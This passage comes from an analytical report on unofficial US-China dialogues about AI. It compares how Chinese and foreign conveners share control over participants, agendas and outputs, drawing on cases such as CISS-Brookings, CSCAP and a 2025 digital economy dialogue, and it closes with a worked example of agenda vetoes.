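No source names a Chinese organiser for the Geneva meetings, so they are the better evidence that Chinese experts will attend without a Chinese co-host. The venue could explain much of the attendance, though. Participants need permission to travel to a meeting in Switzerland or Thailand, but the organisers don't need a partner institution. Brookings and CISS also meet in third countries, so a neutral venue is useful with or without a co-convener.

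Inviting people of several nationalities may have helped INHR. A Chinese expert who meets with Indians, Russians and Europeans is less exposed than one who faces only Americans, and can more easily describe the trip at home as international cooperation. This explanation fits the Geneva meetings less well, since they brought together North American companies and Chinese institutions.

The timing was favourable too. The second Geneva meeting took place a month before Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks, and both the Geneva and Thailand meetings came before the reports of tighter travel controls. An outside organiser might have more trouble arranging the same meetings in late 2026, particularly in getting company engineers to attend.

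The public record is also biased towards dialogues that succeeded. If a foreign organiser invited ten Chinese experts and all of them declined for lack of a trusted Chinese partner, the organiser would have little reason to announce it. Nobody has published a count of such failures. For dialogues that did take place, ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* attributes a count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West to Concordia AI, which may also be the source of Thorbecke's figure of about a dozen.

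Attendance is also a low standard for success. Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. A foreign organiser could fill every Chinese seat and learn only what it could have read in a government document. A co-convener who knows the participants might choose people willing to say more, or the most cautious ones.

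The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has convened Chinese experts both with and without an announced Chinese co-host. Its *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* presents a draft code that came out of two years of consultations with Chinese, American and other experts, and mentions no Chinese co-host. The draft resembles the code that Shanahan remembered from around 2020, but the centre does not mention INHR, so these may have been separate efforts. The centre co-hosted its later China-Europe meetings with CISS. It had already gathered Chinese experts without announcing a partner, so it probably wanted more from CISS than help getting them to attend.

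## What shared control of agendas and participant lists brings and costs

INHR and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue have both worked with and without an announced Chinese partner, so a foreign organiser planning a meeting abroad can often choose whether to have one. It is hard to judge which option is better from the AI dialogues alone, because most keep their agendas and guest lists private.

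Two other dialogues are better documented. One is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of national committees that dates from the early 1990s and supports official security talks in the region. China joined in December 1996. The other is a US-China dialogue on the digital economy that met in Beijing in October 2025. Its conveners then published a list of both delegations, along with the participants' joint text, in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025).

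### The cases side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the organisers' accounts omit the point. "Not found" is a weaker claim, because the answer may be public somewhere.

| Dialogue | Who chose the Chinese participants | Who set the agenda | Venue | Funder | Access to officials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS and Brookings, since 2019 | CISS | Teams took turns writing scenarios; final say not found | Third countries; online during the pandemic | Minderoo Foundation and Berggruen Institute | Through former officials and CISS's work for ministries | Two glossaries; mostly separate reports |
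| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Beijing | Not disclosed | Senior Chinese officials came on the second day | Statement with individual signatures |
| Concordia AI and five other hosts, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Shanghai | Not found | Not disclosed | Short announcement |
| CnAISDA evening dialogue, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not found | Shanghai | Not found | Foreign embassy officials attended | Organiser's summary |
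| Shaikh Group, 2023 | Not found | Not found | Geneva | Not found | Organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials | None found |
| INHR and CNAS, since 2018 | Not disclosed; CACDA may have helped | Not found | Thailand and elsewhere | Founders Pledge, possibly others | American team met Pentagon officials | White paper on testing |
| CSCAP working groups | Leaders of the Chinese committee, with Foreign Ministry vetting | Usually the group's chairs | Various Asia-Pacific cities | Members' dues, foundations and governments | Officials took part privately | Policy memoranda |
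| Digital economy dialogue, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Beijing | Not disclosed | Former officials took part | Joint consensus agreement |

The columns on participants and agendas matter most for judging control, but they have the most gaps. It is clear who chose the Chinese participants in only one of the six AI dialogues, the one between CISS and Brookings. For the other five, it is possible to tell what happened at a meeting with a Chinese partner, but rarely what the partner insisted on.

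### What a Chinese partner can add

The best-supported benefit is permission to hold meetings, though this applies mainly in mainland China, where most foreign NGOs need a Chinese partner unit. Both IDAIS meetings there had one, while the Shaikh Group announced none for its meetings in Geneva. CSCAP instead needed China's agreement to join, because its founders considered Chinese membership essential to any credible regional body. China could therefore set conditions before it joined.

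A partner can also give participants political cover if someone at home accuses them of helping a rival. Fu Ying at CISS and the Shanghai official who opened Concordia's 2024 forum may have provided such cover, though the evidence is indirect. The Shaikh Group may have provided similar cover by briefing governments beforehand.

A Chinese partner cannot protect the Americans in the same way, and may even make them more vulnerable to political attack. Guest and colleagues recall that President Johnson's administration avoided the Pugwash Conferences for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. American organisers still have to build support in Washington, whoever their Chinese partner is.

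A third benefit is that Chinese partners know whom to invite. The evidence includes the Chinese newcomers at the IDAIS meetings in China and the military experts on CISS's team. Asia Society describes Concordia AI as the most active Track II connector between the Chinese and foreign safety communities.

Guest and colleagues recommend participants who are well connected to the groups a dialogue hopes to influence and willing to look beyond official positions. These two qualities can conflict when a Chinese partner helps choose participants. The partner can judge connections much better than a foreigner can, but it has less reason to propose someone who might depart from the official line, because an embarrassing participant could damage its standing.

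The evidence for the fourth benefit, a route to officials, is better for CSCAP than for any of the AI dialogues. The political scientist Sheldon Simon interviewed committee members from 11 countries for a study in CSCAP's collection *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy*. He describes how the ASEAN Regional Forum, the official security body that CSCAP supports, could not agree on what "preventive diplomacy" meant and asked CSCAP to hold two meetings on the subject. The second meeting produced a definition, and the forum adopted a version of CSCAP's paper in 2001.

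CSCAP members also wrote a model for defence white papers, in which governments explain their military policies. Mongolia and Vietnam used it, and China applied parts of it in two of its own white papers. Similar documentary evidence would make the claims about the Brookings dialogue and the Biden-Xi nuclear statement much easier to assess. An earlier version of the study, Simon's *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (2001), found some evidence that expert networks help governments innovate and build consensus. But adopting a definition of preventive diplomacy was easier than practising it, and most of the members Simon interviewed thought that governments did not yet trust each other enough to do so.

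A Chinese partner may connect foreign organisers with the wrong officials. According to Asia Society, China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Fu Ying is honorary dean. But the ministry cannot direct the planning commission, the internet regulator or the army. A foreign organiser who wants to change how China tests AI models could brief receptive diplomats without ever reaching the people who write the rules.

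The last benefit is joint ownership of the results. Guest and colleagues think dialogues work best when participants feel they are "co-creating" the outcome. Participants in the digital economy dialogue issued a single text in which each side accepted something awkward. The Chinese participants acknowledged that China could lose market share if it retaliated with controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The Americans agreed that tariffs and export controls had hurt both economies. If the American convener had published the text on its own, readers could not have known that the Chinese participants accepted these points.

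Joint texts can also be vague. One recommendation is to "redouble efforts to find common ground" on AI safety and security, which hardly anyone would oppose. Others are more useful. The participants wanted the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and they preferred compatible safety tests to a uniform standard. CISS and Brookings avoid having to agree on wording by publishing most of their work separately, while IDAIS participants can decline to sign.

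### How CSCAP restricted Taiwan's participation

CSCAP is also the best-documented case of a dialogue dropping a topic. Herman Kraft, a political scientist and member of the Philippine committee, explains in CSCAP's collection that the founders wanted a place to discuss security with China, and that an unofficial body seemed a safe way to handle the question of Taiwan. Before joining, China demanded that members never discuss Taiwan or relations across the Taiwan Strait, and that Taiwan not have its own committee. The other committees accepted both demands.

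CSCAP allowed limited Taiwanese participation. Members agreed on terms for it in December 1996, the month China joined, but no one from Taiwan attended a working group for another two years. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *CSCAP Structure* describes the arrangement as observer status for individual experts. In November 2009 the Chinese committee presented terms for CSCAP's larger General Conference. Under these terms, only scholars on a pre-approved list could attend, and they could not use a name that implied a separate Taiwanese committee. Kraft saw some progress in this because it opened the conference to people from Taiwan.

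China's terms went further than the delegation model by also limiting who could come from elsewhere. Brookings accepts CISS's choice of Chinese experts, but it might object if CISS wanted to approve experts from Singapore or Japan. A foreign organiser should settle this early if it plans to include Taiwanese engineers, who would be obvious guests at a meeting on advanced chips.

China had less influence over other subjects. CSCAP's Steering Committee took no position on the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim, because China objected strongly. But the working group on maritime cooperation commissioned papers on the islands, and in 1997 its members discussed proposals for joint management of the area. A Chinese partner may therefore be able to keep a topic out of an official conclusion without stopping experts from discussing it in a smaller group.

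Organisers can also take a topic elsewhere. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a US organisation, has brought together people from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan for about three decades, according to its *Cross-Taiwan Strait Specialists*. Participants in its discussions covered Taiwan's elections and suggested that Beijing disavow any intention to interfere in them (NCAFP, 2026). Specialists therefore continued to discuss a subject that CSCAP's members had given up, but in a forum with weaker links to the region's official security talks.

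Refusing China's terms can also mean losing Chinese participation. In 1989 the International Political Science Association admitted Taiwan's association as a full member without a compromise over its name. The Chinese association then withdrew for more than thirty years, according to *Political Scientists Track II Diplomacy*. An academic association can function without Chinese members, but CSCAP's founders thought a regional security body could not. A US-China dialogue on AI cannot either, which gives the Chinese side a strong bargaining position.

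China was not the only country to limit what these bodies could do. CSCAP members kept nuclear weapons off their own agenda as too contentious. When they sent the official forum guidelines on maritime cooperation, the forum's maritime group rejected them, apparently because an American naval officer feared that new rules would restrict the US Navy. Guest and colleagues' advice not to dwell on military AI would also narrow an agenda. If a subject is missing from an agenda, the Chinese partner, the Western convener or a funder may have removed it, or someone may have left it out because they expected an objection that nobody made.

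### Kraft's argument about closeness to government

Kraft (2000), in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, argues that Track II's connections to government give it influence but also reduce its independence. He was writing mainly about a group of Southeast Asian institutes that advised their governments. Their closeness to ministers gave them privileged information and a direct way to influence policy. But they needed to stay on good terms with officials, which discouraged them from criticising policy and made their analysis less useful.

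Kraft gives the example of the 1997 coup in Cambodia. Some of the institutes drafted a statement criticising it, but others objected that this would interfere in another country's affairs, and the group never released the statement. The text still reached several foreign ministers through the institutes' connections, which had also helped keep it from becoming public.

Over time, too much closeness could also reduce influence, because officials have little need for outside experts who repeat what their own staff already think. Simon found a mild case of this in CSCAP, where nobody had to veto the subject of missile defence. An Australian academic told him that members of one working group had shown little interest in new thinking on it, because some of those from major powers assumed their governments would ignore such ideas.

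Distance from government does not solve the problem. Kraft compares Track II with what he calls Track 3, more independent meetings of activists and non-governmental groups. Track 3 participants can say what they think, but often lack an audience able and willing to act on it. In a 2009 postscript, he noted that CSCAP's leaders had responded to the network's weaknesses by moving even closer to the official forum. He thought Track II participants might have to accept the dilemma.

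His argument fits CISS quite well. Because CISS works for ministries, officials are more likely to hear about the Brookings dialogue, but its experts are less likely to criticise those ministries in public. The argument probably applies less to IDAIS, where the reputations of scientists such as Yao do not depend on a ministry. Concordia AI is harder to place, since it is more independent than CISS but also more exposed.

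Kraft studied a few institutes in countries with very different political systems, and he could not show what they would have achieved with more independence. He knew the network from the inside, so he had good access to its disputes, but he had no comparison group. His article helps explain how the trade-off works, but it cannot show how large the trade-off is for a Chinese university or laboratory.

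### Companies, critics and repeat participants

The published delegation lists from the digital economy dialogue show who attended. The National Committee convened the meeting, the eighth in the series, with the China-U.S. Green Fund. This table counts each person by the main institution on the list.

| Type of institution | Chinese delegation | American delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | 2 |
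| Research institutes | 3 | 0 |
| Associations and non-profit bodies | 4 | 2 |
| Companies, including investors and consultancies | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

The Chinese team was twice as large as the American one and much more academic. Its two company representatives came from the silicon industry and from corporate boards, while the American team included investors, an insurer and a consultant. Neither list includes anyone from a leading AI developer. The participants apparently saw this as a weakness, because they recommended including AI companies in future dialogues and wanted leading laboratories to discuss how humans might lose control of AI systems.

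The presence of a Chinese co-convener does not fully explain why companies are missing. Large Chinese companies were also absent from the Shaikh Group's talks, which had no announced Chinese co-host. Companies have their own reasons to stay away, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad publicity at home. They may also see little benefit in a dialogue that cannot change the rules they have to follow.

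It is even harder to tell whether conveners leave out critics. The digital economy text covers export controls, tariffs and American industrial policy in detail, but has no recommendation on state censorship or surveillance. The Chinese convener may have kept out people who would have raised those subjects, or perhaps nobody considered them part of the digital economy. A list of participants does not show who else was considered, and conveners are unlikely to publish the names or types of people they rejected.

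Conveners in China and in other countries exclude people. In the early 2000s, the Foreign Ministry vetted all the Chinese specialists in the working groups of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), and only 15 of the Chinese committee's 45 members came from universities or think tanks outside government agencies. But Simon also found that Malaysia's committee did not invite a leading Malaysian security specialist, apparently for personal reasons, although Singapore's committee regularly did. In South Korea, fewer than ten people controlled a committee of more than 60.

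The American committee was open to almost any specialist who paid a modest fee, but members had to pay for their own travel to working groups, so the best expert on a subject did not always attend. This selection is milder than vetting by a ministry because nobody judges the specialist's opinions. The effect on the foreign partner can still be similar, since in either case the person it most needs to hear from may be absent.

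A related problem is that the dialogues draw on a narrow circle of participants. Xiao Qian belongs to both the Brookings dialogue and the digital economy dialogue, and Xue Lan is connected to IDAIS, CnAISDA and AIR Net. Kraft complained in 2000 that organisers of Track II meetings in Asia kept inviting the same people, which encouraged participants to think alike. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found a similarly narrow range in Track II dialogues on AI, where most participants worked on foreign policy or military affairs and few were technical experts or came from industry. Sun is a fellow at CISS, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

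Inviting some of the same people back is useful because, as Guest and colleagues point out, people who meet several times develop stronger relationships and already know the rules of the discussion. The IDAIS meetings in China had both returning and new participants, which suggests that a Chinese host can bring in new people if the organisers want it to. Replacing a few participants from one Tsinghua institute with colleagues from the same institute would bring in fewer new ideas.

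### Doubts at home about independence

An American senator or a Chinese security official may suspect that a jointly organised dialogue serves the other side. Pugwash faced this suspicion during the Cold War. Guest and colleagues report that some groups ignored it because they saw it as too friendly to communism, and others because they saw it as too hostile. It also lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered biased towards communism.

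Chinese co-conveners face the same suspicion, sometimes with good reason. Simon could hardly distinguish China's CSCAP committee from official diplomacy, since two serving ambassadors led it. Other committees were not fully independent either. Canada's relied mostly on government money, and Russia's had the foreign ministry as its institutional sponsor. The American committee took no government subsidy, which protected its independence but left it struggling to pay its annual dues.

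More openness could reduce these doubts. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering, believed that inviting journalists made its recommendations more legitimate. Few Chinese or American officials would speak freely in front of reporters, so inviting them would not suit most AI dialogues. Organisers could still publish their funders and the names of participants who agree to be named, and say who chose each team. The digital economy dialogue published participants' names but did not disclose its funders or who chose each team.

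### A worked example with 12 topics

The cost of sharing an agenda depends on how far the two conveners disagree. Suppose they start with 12 possible topics, and each may strike out four without giving a reason. A foreign organiser working alone would keep eight. With a co-convener, between four and eight topics remain, depending on how many of the same topics both strike.

| Topics that both conveners strike | Topics left | Extra topics the foreign organiser loses |
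|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the foreign organiser loses no topics by sharing control, because it would have struck the same four itself. In the last row, it loses half of the topics it would have kept alone. If each convener struck four topics at random, the two lists would share 1.3 topics on average, leaving about 5.3 on the agenda. Real conveners do not choose at random. For example, both might strike intelligence gathering, while only the Americans strike export controls and only the Chinese strike surveillance.

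An outsider who sees only the final agenda cannot tell which convener struck which topic. Even an agenda with just four topics does not show that the Chinese partner was more restrictive, since each convener removed the same number. This makes it hard to measure Chinese influence from published programmes. The conveners could solve this problem by keeping a private record of the topics each one struck and releasing it after a few years.

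The example treats every topic as equally important, which is rarely true. CSCAP lost one main subject when China joined, but the founders had especially wanted a safe place to discuss it. Excluding a person is also different from excluding a topic, because participants can still discuss a forbidden topic over dinner, while someone who is not invited cannot join in at all.

### Ways to divide control

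Mutual vetoes, as in the example, protect each convener from a topic or guest that could cause serious trouble at home. They suit a small meeting that has to produce a joint statement, because neither side will sign a text on a subject it never wanted to discuss. They also encourage caution, since a convener loses nothing by using all four strikes. Asking for a reason for each strike, or letting the other side reword a topic before it is removed, would make conveners think harder before using one.

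CSCAP's rule for its conclusions is gentler than a veto. A committee can register reservations about part of a recommendation and still let the others endorse it, on the understanding that it will not have to comply with that part. The network approved guidelines on maritime cooperation this way, although some members objected to passages on naval cooperation and surveillance. An AI dialogue could do the same with a proposal for outside inspection of laboratories, and readers would then see a disagreement that a veto would have hidden.

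When each side chooses its own delegation, as in the Brookings dialogue, the foreign organiser has no say over the Chinese team but keeps full control over its own. Each side could reduce the risk of an unbalanced team by asking the other to include particular experts, such as an engineer who tests models. Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with different views of the other country, so that a team is not all hawks or all doves.

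Reserving places is a more direct way to include missing groups. For a meeting of 20 people, two conveners might each choose six participants freely and reserve the other eight places for four company engineers, two people new to the dialogue and two people from third countries. The organisers also have to agree on who selects people for the reserved places. When China's CSCAP committee needed a specialist for a working group, it asked the relevant government agency to supply one. Under that practice, a place reserved for "a cybersecurity expert" could easily go to a police official.

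Choosing participants from third countries requires similar care because most countries with leading AI experts are US allies, according to Guest and colleagues. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear US ally. The Chinese side might therefore see two extra guests from Britain and Canada as additions to the American side.

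The conveners could also reserve topics. Suppose each convener in the 12-topic example can protect two topics from being struck by the other. If they protect different topics and their strike lists do not overlap, four topics remain, as before. But these are now the two topics each side cares about most, instead of four that neither found worth striking. This takes some trust, because each side has to accept two discussions it might have preferred to avoid.

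Alternating chairs are better for a long series. One convener sets the agenda for the first meeting and the other for the second, so two meetings with six topics each could cover all 12. The Brookings dialogue used a limited form of alternation when its teams took turns writing scenarios. Chairs can have real power. In CSCAP's working groups, they usually set the agenda and chose the researchers whose papers formed the basis for recommendations.

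When conveners take turns setting the agenda, one that dislikes the other's agenda may send junior people or postpone the meeting. This is less likely if it will set the next agenda, so taking turns works best when both sides expect the series to continue. For a single workshop, two co-chairs could each run half of the sessions.

Organisers can also combine these arrangements, for example by letting each side choose its own delegation while the chair alternates. A foreign organiser should agree on the arrangement in writing with its partner before the partner submits an agenda and guest list for conference approval in China.
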